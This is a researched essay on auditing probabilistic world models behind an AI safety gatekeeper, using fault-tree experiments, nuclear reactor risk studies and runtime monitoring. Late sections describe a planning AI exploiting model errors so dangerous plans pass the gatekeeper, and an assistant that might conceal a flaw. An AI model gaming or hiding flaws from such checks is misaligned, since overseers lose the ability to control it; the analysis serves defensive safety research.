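Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment on whether people notice omissions. They showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six specific branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and one for all other problems. Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief.

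Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "other" problems. The shortened tree left out three branches, so "other" now included those failures too, and by the first group's estimates it should have risen to 46.8 per cent. Students who saw the shortened tree gave a figure only twice as high as the original 7.8 per cent. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

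In the pump room, an error of this size could change the gatekeeper's decision. If causes missing from the model account for 46.8 per cent of floods, the true flood risk is 0.0011 / 0.532, or about 0.0021, which is above the limit of 0.002. An auditor who thought the missing causes accounted for only 15.6 per cent would estimate the risk at 0.0013 and approve the model.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the fault in fault-trees*, tested several explanations for this effect and concluded that a major reason is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Omissions may therefore be harder to notice in a model that looks complete, because the listed causes come to mind first.

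Engineers already rely on experts to check fault trees by reading them. In *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) say one advantage of fault trees is that people from different disciplines can use the same tree to discuss a system. But they warn that the experts' judgement is subjective and prone to error.

In *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (2022), specialists from the heating company Intergas reviewed fault trees that software had learned from domestic heater data. They confirmed that the trees contained meaningful relationships and, for failures they already understood well, that the important variables were present. This is good evidence that experts can recognise causes they know about, but it does not show that they would notice a missing cause of a failure they did not understand. The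 trees also recorded correlations, and the specialists' approval does not prove that these were causal.

### Sensitivity analysis

Besides reading a model, auditors can use a computer to calculate what follows from its rules and find which lines matter most. Sensitivity analysis identifies these lines by changing the model's numbers and measuring how much the answer changes. The pump room's arithmetic circuit showed that the flood risk is far more sensitive to the probability of a power cut than to the probability that pump A fails.

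The computer can also work out how wrong each number could be before the site exceeded its limit.

| Number | Value in the program | Highest value within the limit | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a power cut | 0.001 | 0.0019 | 1.9 times |
| Failure probability of pump A alone | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| Failure probability of both pumps | 0.01 | 0.032 | 3.2 times |

The power-cut probability has the least room for error, so the auditor should ask for records of power cuts as well as an expert's estimate. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

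The most important number depends on the plan, so the computer should repeat the analysis for each new kind of request. With pump A out for service, for example, the site floods if the power goes out or pump B fails. The flood risk is then almost equally sensitive to errors of the same size in either probability. Pump B contributes most of the risk because it is ten times as likely to fail as the power is to go out.

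Sensitivity analysis can only test what is already in the model. If the program had no power-cut rule, the analysis would direct the auditor to the pumps' maintenance records and give no hint that the electricity supply mattered. One way to allow for omissions is to add a line for an unknown cause that floods the site by itself:

```
0.0009::other_cause.
flood :- other_cause.
```

With this line the flood risk is just below 0.002, so the site can tolerate other causes that produce a flood about once in 1,100 days. The auditor can now ask whether the engineers have good evidence that unlisted causes are rarer than that. About nine years without such a flood would give 95 per cent confidence of this, as long as conditions stayed the same. The auditor still wouldn't know what the missing causes were, or whether an AI's plan would make them more likely.

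### Tests and AI assistants

Auditors can also compare a model's less obvious predictions with records. Software makes the same kind of comparison when a language model writes the rules. For example, the correct pump program predicts that both pumps will be down on about four days in ten years. A program with the same overall failure rate for each pump but no shared cause predicts fewer than one such day.

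Changing how a model is presented might also help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, the warning led people to make larger corrections whether or not they could see the formula. Their third experiment suggests that auditors should write down their own expectations before they see a model. Siu and colleagues make three proposals that they have not tested. They suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that people cannot simply approve the one in front of them. They also suggest showing examples of what the rules allow, and borrowing training methods from auditing and law, where people learn to look for violations.

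Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit those most carefully. AI could do much of the searching this requires, and ARIA's programme therefore funds work on tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would help people state their requirements and focus on the most important decisions. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Ammann presents these abilities as goals and reports no tests of them.

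An AI assistant is most useful when it finds a specific counterexample, because people can check it without trusting the assistant. For example, it might suggest that leaves could block the inlet and flood the site while both pumps are running. An engineer can confirm this by inspecting the inlet. People learn much less if the assistant finds nothing, because it may miss the same flaws as the language model that wrote the program, or it might be misaligned and conceal a flaw. Ammann accepts that the benefit from AI will depend partly on how reliable and well aligned it is.

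The programme also includes a monitor that would compare new observations with the world model while the system runs and report any that did not fit. If the water rose to flood level while both pumps were working, the pump program would give that observation a probability of zero, which would show that a cause was missing. But the monitor could warn of a flood in advance only if the model also predicted the water level. Otherwise, engineers might learn about the missing cause only after an accident.

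### Larger models

The clearest successes in these experiments involved very small models. The warning about unusual flats worked with a two-feature formula, and the flaw that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found by inspection was in a single number. A world model for a hospital might have thousands of rules, and Cyc reached about 30 million assertions.

Even very good auditors would struggle with a model of that size. Suppose an auditor catches each error with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of catching all the errors is 60 per cent if the model contains ten, but only 0.6 per cent if it contains 100. Adding a second auditor who was equally good and made independent mistakes would raise the chance of catching all 100 to 78 per cent. But the mechanics and the students in the fault-tree experiment underestimated the same missing branches, so a second auditor may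 help much less than this.

Sensitivity analysis can reduce the work of an audit by identifying the lines that matter most for a particular limit. A computer can do this quickly, even for a model with thousands of rules, if the model compiles into a small circuit. Researchers could test whether the analysis helps auditors by deleting known causes from working models and counting how many auditors notice with and without it. Until someone runs this test on large probabilistic models, a gatekeeper's operator has no good estimate of how many errors an audit will miss.

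## Have explicit models held up in real use?

The experiments on auditing used small models and volunteers, but nuclear engineers have relied on large explicit models for half a century. They calculate the risk of a reactor accident with fault trees, which, like the pump program, are a form of probabilistic logic. Dalrymple and colleagues name nuclear plants among the systems whose safety standards AI should match. Reactors have run long enough for anyone to compare the calculated risk with the number of accidents.

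### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it can melt if the cooling fails. In the early 1970s, American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was far too little to show how rare meltdowns were. Norman Rasmussen of MIT therefore led a team that calculated the risk from the parts of the plant. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

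The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path through the tree is one possible accident. If a meltdown takes two failures, for example, its probability is

P(pipe bursts) × P(emergency cooling fails, given a burst pipe)

A fault tree supplies the second factor. It starts from the failure of the emergency cooling and works back, through logical "and" and "or" connections, to pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes, whose rates engineers know from experience. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a system will fail even if it has never failed.

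Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths and added up the probabilities of those that led to a meltdown. The total was one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. The team admitted that nobody could prove the list of paths complete, but thought a missing accident was unlikely to change the overall risk much. In its summary, the team wrote that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people in a year.

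After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed outside reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the calculations poor. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, because the study had handled shared causes of failure badly, which could make the figure too low, and had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which could make it too high. They were certain only that the real uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. An industry rebuttal, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, told Congress in a January 1979 statement that the commission did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable, though it supported wider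 use of the method.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. According to WASH-1400, the chance of a meltdown in that time was 2 per cent, or about 10 per cent at the pessimistic end of its range. One accident was not enough to refute the study, and *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the study's estimate for a release like the one at Three Mile Island consistent with the accident.

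Chernobyl followed in 1986. In 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima after an earthquake and a tsunami. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors that had suffered significant melting by the end of 2012. The first two rows of the table are Raju's, and the rest come from an NRC report on risk assessment that collects several other counts.

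| Reactors included | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| All reactors ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |
| US water-cooled reactors | 1 | about 3,840 | 3,840 |

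WASH-1400 estimated that American water-cooled reactors would have one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. That rate implies a 17 per cent chance of at least one meltdown in those reactors' 3,840 reactor-years of operation, and there was one, so the American record is too short to confirm or refute the estimate. Applied to commercial reactors worldwide, the same rate predicts about 0.8 meltdowns by 2012. There were six or eight, but they include Chernobyl, which was a very different Soviet design.

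The figures that manufacturers give for newer designs are much lower. Raju lists estimates from one meltdown per 1.4 million reactor-years to one per 10 million. To test them, he started by treating every accident frequency λ as equally plausible and updated on n accidents in T reactor-years, which gives

P(λ | n) = T(λT)ⁿe^(−λT) / n!

Even under assumptions that favour the industry, the calculated probability that the true frequency is as low as one in 10 million was 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

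The NRC's staff object that such calculations treat all plants as identical and unchanging. Models of American plants alone give risks that differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries often respond to an accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". Raju tried to meet the objection by allowing safety to improve exponentially over time and vary between regions, but the result barely changed.

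Raju's result is convincing for the reactors that people have run. It is weaker evidence about new designs, which may be safer, but nobody can confirm the manufacturers' figures from experience. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that meltdowns happen less than once per two million reactor-years would take six million reactor-years without one, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors running.

In the dispute over how to count Fukushima, Raju counts three accidents because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is right for an average rate, but three meltdowns caused by one tsunami are much weaker evidence against a model than three separate accidents would be. At the rate in WASH-1400, the chance of at least one meltdown in 1,900 reactor-years is 9 per cent, while the chance of three or more independent meltdowns is about one in 7,500.

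### Shared causes and missing scenarios

Early estimates of the risk of nuclear reactor accidents often treated failures as independent when they might share a cause. According to Raju, General Electric estimated in 1966 that the chance of a catastrophic failure was one in a million per year, because three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. Multiplying those rates gives one in a million only if the subsystems fail independently.

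WASH-1400 tried to allow for shared causes, but Lewis and colleagues showed how arbitrary its method was. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which help to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails with probability 0.0001. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all of them, the figure is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper limits and took the square root of their product:

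√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher than the study's figure. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and recommended reporting a range instead. A gatekeeper that followed this advice would use the upper limit of the range, which is a thousand times the study's figure.

Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each generator failed independently with probability 0.1 per year, the probability of exactly 12 failing together would be about 10⁻¹¹. If a wave of that size comes once in a thousand years, that figure is too low by a factor of almost 100 million.

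Other errors came from scenarios that the models left out or barely covered. In March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. According to the NRC report, WASH-1400 analysed the fire's implications only cursorily. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Engineers later developed detailed fire models. They had also concentrated on reactors at full power until French researchers found, around 1990, that a reactor at low power or shut down could be about as risky under some conditions.

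Expert risk estimates still differ by large factors. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the published risks of 11 Japanese reactors with those of American reactors of the same generation. It covers only accidents that start inside the plant while it is running, excluding earthquakes and tsunamis. The Japanese figures were about ten times lower on average. Extra safety equipment installed after Fukushima might explain a factor of two. Much of the rest seems to come from modelling choices and from the failure rates that engineers assume for parts such as pumps and diesel generators. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that a low figure is not a direct measure of safety. Under a fixed regulatory limit, the same kind of reactor could pass in one country and fail in the other.

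### What the method got right

The models did much better at identifying weak points. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks and operator mistakes contributed heavily to the risk of a meltdown. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, a small coolant leak and operator mistakes both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the method, because official inquiries then called for more risk assessment.

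The models also drew attention to station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Risk assessments prompted the NRC to require in 1988 that plants be able to keep the core cool through a blackout of a specified length. An NRC comparison of several plants found that blackouts contributed to the risk at every one. The Fukushima accident was a station blackout, so the method had identified this kind of accident decades earlier, although estimates of how often a tsunami might cause one were poor.

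Predictions about individual parts have held up well. The NRC report describes studies that compared the failure rates in the models with records of real components and found them generally consistent. For whole safety systems, the calculated and observed reliability agreed reasonably well for four of the five types compared. Engineers have plenty of data on pumps and valves, but their predictions become much less certain when they combine the failure rates of individual parts to estimate the probability of an accident that almost never happens.

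The difference between two calculations is also more reliable than either total. To find how much a change to a plant would add to the risk, engineers run the same model with and without the change, and many of the model's errors cancel. In the pump room, an unknown cause that floods the site once in 1,100 days adds nearly the same amount to the risk whether or not pump A is in service. This supports Ammann's idea of limiting the harm an AI may add compared with doing nothing. However, the errors cancel only if the AI's plan does not affect the causes missing from the model.

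The NRC does not let the models decide by themselves. It also requires safety margins, monitoring and several independent layers of protection.

### NET-VISA

SRL-style models have had their clearest success in detecting earthquakes and nuclear explosions. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty has sensors around the world, and its software has to work out which signals come from the same event. Nobody knows in advance how many events there were, so this is a problem of unknown objects, as with the radar blips in Milch's model. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth built NET-VISA, a probabilistic model of the whole process, and published their main results in 2013.

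The model generates a random number of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. The probability that a station detects an event depends on its magnitude, its depth and its distance from the station. If the station does detect it, the signal arrives at

time of event + travel time through the Earth + random error

Geophysicists know the travel times well, and past records show how large each station's errors are and how often it reports noise. NET-VISA searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals together.

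NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the automatic system the organisation was using, and it found some that human analysts had missed. In January 2018 the organisation's data centre in Vienna began using it as an additional source of possible events for analysts to review. Because people check the results, NET-VISA does not need a guaranteed limit on its errors. Like Tuffy and Felix in most of their tests, it looks for the single most probable history, not for the probability of harm.

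### DeepDive

DeepDive extracted facts from text. Christopher Ré's research group developed it after Tuffy and Felix, and like them it used weighted logical rules. Users wrote rules about, for example, which words suggest that a fossil species comes from a particular rock formation. DeepDive turned the rules into a large network of possible facts, learned the weights from examples and estimated each fact's probability by sampling.

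In palaeontology, a version of DeepDive extracted data from scientific articles about as well as human readers did on several difficult tasks. Police and prosecutors used another version to search online advertisements for signs of human trafficking. DeepDive also plotted its probabilities against the results, so users could see whether about nine in ten of the facts with a probability of 0.9 were true. A user can do this in an afternoon by checking a few hundred facts, but nobody can check a one-in-a-million probability of a meltdown this way.

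DeepDive's technology was a commercial success. Members of the group founded Lattice Data, which Apple bought in 2017. But active development of DeepDive ended, and Ré's group moved on to Snorkel, in which people write rules to label training examples and a neural network learns from the labels. The rules were now used to train the network instead of serving as a model that people could read. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, at least for tasks where accuracy matters more than a guarantee.

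Newer SRL systems don't yet have this kind of record. *StaR Maps* (Flade, Kohaut and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilistic logic to help vehicles navigate with inaccurate maps. The software randomly shifts the roads and buildings of a crowd-sourced map many times, then calculates, for example, the probability that a given point is more than 30 metres from a road. The tests used real map data but were research experiments, and users have to supply the assumptions about how inaccurate the map is.

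### Why feedback matters most

| System | Are the mechanisms well understood? | Is the domain narrow? | How much feedback is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | Yes, seismic waves | Yes | Analysts review events every day |
| DeepDive | No, the weights come from examples | Yes, one subject at a time | Readers can check any extracted fact |
| Reactor models | Mostly | Yes, one plant at a time | Plenty on parts, very little on meltdowns |

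DeepDive worked without a physical theory, and reactor models have good physics but have not produced overall risk figures that everyone trusts. Three examples can't prove much, but they suggest that frequent feedback matters more than known physics. A gatekeeper for a pump room could get feedback on pumps and power cuts within a few years. One that guards against a catastrophe would, at best, be like the reactor models, with good physics but too little feedback for everyone to trust its overall risk figures.

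The nuclear industry gets more feedback by studying near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC review of 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. The reviewers found 169 events that could have led to serious core damage, and considered 52 of them significant. An AI company could keep a similar record of plans that the gatekeeper approved but that turned out differently than predicted, even if nobody was harmed.

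### From the model to the world

A proof about a model applies to the world only while the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a model stays right for n steps, where ε is the maximum chance that a model that has been right so far goes wrong at the next step. If ε is 0.001, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model for a thousand steps is guaranteed only a 37 per cent chance of being safe in reality. For a 99 per cent guarantee, ε would have to be about 0.00001, and engineers would need to see around 300,000 steps without an error to be confident that it was that small.

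If the specification allows some risk p, the possible model errors add to it:

real risk ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

In the pump room, the risk of a flood within 30 days is 0.032 with both pumps in service. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong each day, the upper bound on the risk rises to 0.062, above the site's monthly limit of 0.05.

These are worst cases, since many errors in a model do no harm. Errors may also occur together. If a model is either always right or wrong from the start, a 0.999 chance of being right at the first step is also its chance of being right at all thousand. But dependence can also weaken the guarantee. If we know only that each step has a 0.001 chance of error overall, and not that this is the chance when the model has been right so far, it might be that no two of the thousand errors ever occur in the same run. Their probabilities would then add up to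 1, so one error would be certain and the guarantee would be worthless.

### An AI that searches for errors

Engineers would normally estimate ε from ordinary operation. Nothing in a reactor searches for gaps in its fault tree, but an AI that searches for plans the gatekeeper will approve may find the model's errors without intending to. Suppose the model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a thousand. If the AI tries 10,000 dangerous plans and the model's errors are independent, about ten will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.995 per cent.

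The AI may even prefer these plans. Safety usually costs money, so a plan that skips maintenance or uses a cheaper electricity supply will often look better on every measure except safety, which the model gets wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, warns that planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In its example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and predicts a clear path, so the planner chooses that path.

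Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem in safety specifications as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that works well in normal situations can stop working when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. The same must be true of the world model. This is the most important difference between a gatekeeper and the systems with a good record, because pumps and earthquakes do not adapt to the model.

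Bengio and colleagues' rule of using the most cautious plausible theory is a partial defence, which helps if at least one of the theories includes the danger. An operator could also limit how many plans the AI may submit, or approve only plans similar to ones that have worked before, but these limits would rule out many of the new ideas that people want from a capable AI.

### Are stated assumptions safer?

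Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

The nuclear record supports the first point. Lewis and colleagues could criticize the control-rod calculation because Rasmussen's team had written it down, and Narukawa and colleagues could compare two countries because operators publish their figures. Nobody could have done this with an engineer's general feeling that a plant was safe. But written assumptions can still be hard to find. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and said that its obscurity made proper review very difficult. Its summary also gave readers more confidence than the calculations deserved.

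The second point is true of guarantees, but people can reduce a risk without guaranteeing anything. Some protections also depend less than others on a complete list of causes. A reactor's containment building, for example, can hold back radioactive material whether the accident began with a burst pipe, a fire or a mistake. Its design relies on assumptions too, such as how much pressure the building can withstand, but nobody has to foresee every way the fuel might melt. The reply is a good answer to people who think testing avoids assumptions, but it doesn't justify relying on a world model alone.

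### Monitoring while the system runs

If a world model will sometimes be wrong, it helps to notice quickly. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, such as those about the weather or the type of road. If an assumption is about to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has a simpler task, such as avoiding a collision, and its world model makes weaker assumptions.

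If monitoring catches nine in ten of the model's errors in time for a safe response, ε effectively falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the guarantee for a thousand steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

How quickly a monitor detects an error depends on the kind of error. If the water rises while both pumps are running, the pump program is clearly missing something. But if the power fails three times as often as the program assumes, the monitor will record about one power cut a year instead of one every three years, and it could take several years to distinguish this from bad luck. If the AI has found a plan that exploits an error, the monitor may record nothing unexpected until the accident happens.

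The backup also has to work in the conditions that made the model fail. At Fukushima, the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But they still needed cooling, and the tsunami that followed disabled the generators meant to power it.
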